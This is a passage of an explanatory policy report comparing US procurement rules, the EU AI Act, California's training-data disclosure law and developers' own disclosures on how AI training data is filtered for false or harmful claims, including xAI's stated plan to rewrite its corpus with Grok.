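The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has gone further in its own draft contract clause. A March 2026 draft called for contractors to "make commercial efforts to ensure" that a model followed the principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. Under the June draft, contractors had to ensure that a model was "developed and monitored" under the principles, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed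 AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* reports. That wording comes closer to addressing training data than the guidance does.

Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, including its use of the principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA made some changes in response to comments and issued the clause at the start of October (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

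The practical difficulty is that the agency buying a model judges whether its answers are truthful. Suppose the US health department buys a model whose output includes the statement that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC describes that statement on its website as "not an evidence-based claim", and the department would decide whether the output was truthful. Within days of the order, the Brennan Center (2025), a legal policy institute, objected that companies would have to satisfy each agency's own definition of truth and neutrality. A vendor that doesn't correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

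A developer that publishes its filtering criteria is probably safer under this order than one that hides them. The neutrality principle makes an exception for judgments that users can readily see, and vendors may comply by disclosing specifications, test results or similar documents.

### What Europe and California make developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for the summary. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

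Developers who crawl the web themselves must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text taken from them. Smaller companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer who uses Common Crawl instead can name it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list domains, but must describe its general approach to choosing which parts to use.

The template also asks how developers remove illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. A blog post claiming that fluoride causes cancer is usually legal, so the answer to this question would not reveal a filter for false claims. The template also excludes "data selection practices" from the answer. A developer could therefore complete the template correctly without mentioning that it had removed thousands of pages about vaccines.

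California's requirement is more direct. Since January 1, 2026, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) has required developers to post a summary covering 12 topics before they release a model to Californians. One topic is whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. A developer that filtered out unreliable medical claims should have to mention it there. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so "we removed unreliable medical text" might be enough, and readers would not learn whether that included articles about wine and heart disease. Lawmakers restated this section of the law in 2025 with the same topics.

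xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block California's training data disclosure law at the end of December 2025. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general told the appeals court that the disclosures help consumers choose between models.

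Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Meanwhile, the law remains in force. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

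### What developers say they remove

The summaries published under California's law are brief. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary divides the training data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's summary also uses broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material.

Developers also publish model cards or system cards, which describe a model and its known risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 describes filtering out personal information and harmful content, and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 mentions safety and quality filtering, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 mentions removing duplicates and classifying text. All three companies have since replaced these models. None of the cards mentions filtering out false claims about health or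 politics.

Developers are more specific about filtering out information on weapons. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for anyone to download in August 2025, describes filtering out hazardous biological knowledge. Anthropic published an experiment on removing text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, described in the section on filtering by content. Companies risk less by describing such a filter, because few customers will object if a chatbot lacks this information.

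Companies that don't mention health myths in their disclosures may still filter them out, because "quality" is a broad term that can include factual reliability, as it did for the Gaperon team.

Olmo 3 is much easier to check. The Allen Institute published the corpus and the code that built it, so a researcher can rerun the filters on Common Crawl, read what they removed, and confirm that none of them checks whether claims are true. OpenAI let people download gpt-oss but did not release its training data, so outsiders can only prompt the finished model and guess what its corpus contained.

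### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

In June 2025, Elon Musk wrote on X, his social network, that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", then retrain Grok on the result. He said other models had learned too much garbage from uncorrected data. He also invited users to reply with "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

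Much of the diagnosis is sound, since uncorrected web text teaches models some falsehoods. But Grok would be the verification standard for everything at once. It would have to correct errors it had learned from the same text, and the models in the MedFact test struggled to tell faulty medical texts from correct ones. Mistakes made by rewriting are also harder to notice than mistakes made by deletion, because the new page looks complete. If Grok rewrote pages about the origin of COVID-19 to favor one theory, the corpus would contain fluent articles for that theory and no visible gap where the others had been.

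There is little public evidence that xAI carried out the plan. It released Grok 4 on July 9, less than three weeks after the announcement. Pretraining alone took longer than that for the largest Olmo 3 model. xAI has far more computing power, but it is unlikely to have rewritten a whole corpus and pretrained a model on it in that time. The Grok 4 model card, from August 2025, lists "internally generated data" among its sources. That could include rewritten pages, though the card doesn't mention any.

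In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok. The launch shows that xAI can have a model rewrite reference articles in very large numbers, but it is not evidence that Grok was retrained on them. xAI could explain whether it was under a California law that requires developers to disclose whether and why they modified their training data, but the company is asking the courts to block that law.

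### Who decides and who can object

| Rules | Who decides what to remove | What the public can see | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Officials set the categories, and developers apply them | The categories, but not the excluded sites | Users can complain about a service |
| US purchasing rules | The developer, though the agency judges the model | The principles, and whatever the vendor publishes | Agency staff can report outputs, and the vendor gets time to correct them |
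| EU summary | The developer, except where the law makes content illegal | Main sources and measures against illegal content | Mainly copyright holders and others whose legal rights are affected |
| California's law | The developer | Whether and why the developer modified the data | The state, if a summary is missing or inadequate |

Suppose a cardiologist writes a careful blog post arguing that the evidence on wine and heart disease is still open, and a developer's filter deletes it as misinformation. In China she could complain about the chatbot's answers, but the standard includes no appeal for owners of excluded sites. The American rules cover vendors and agencies, so she would have no part in the process. In Europe she could look for her site in the developer's list of domains, but a small blog would probably be missing from it even if nothing had been filtered. In California she might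 read that the developer had removed unreliable health information, but she couldn't tell whether that included her post.
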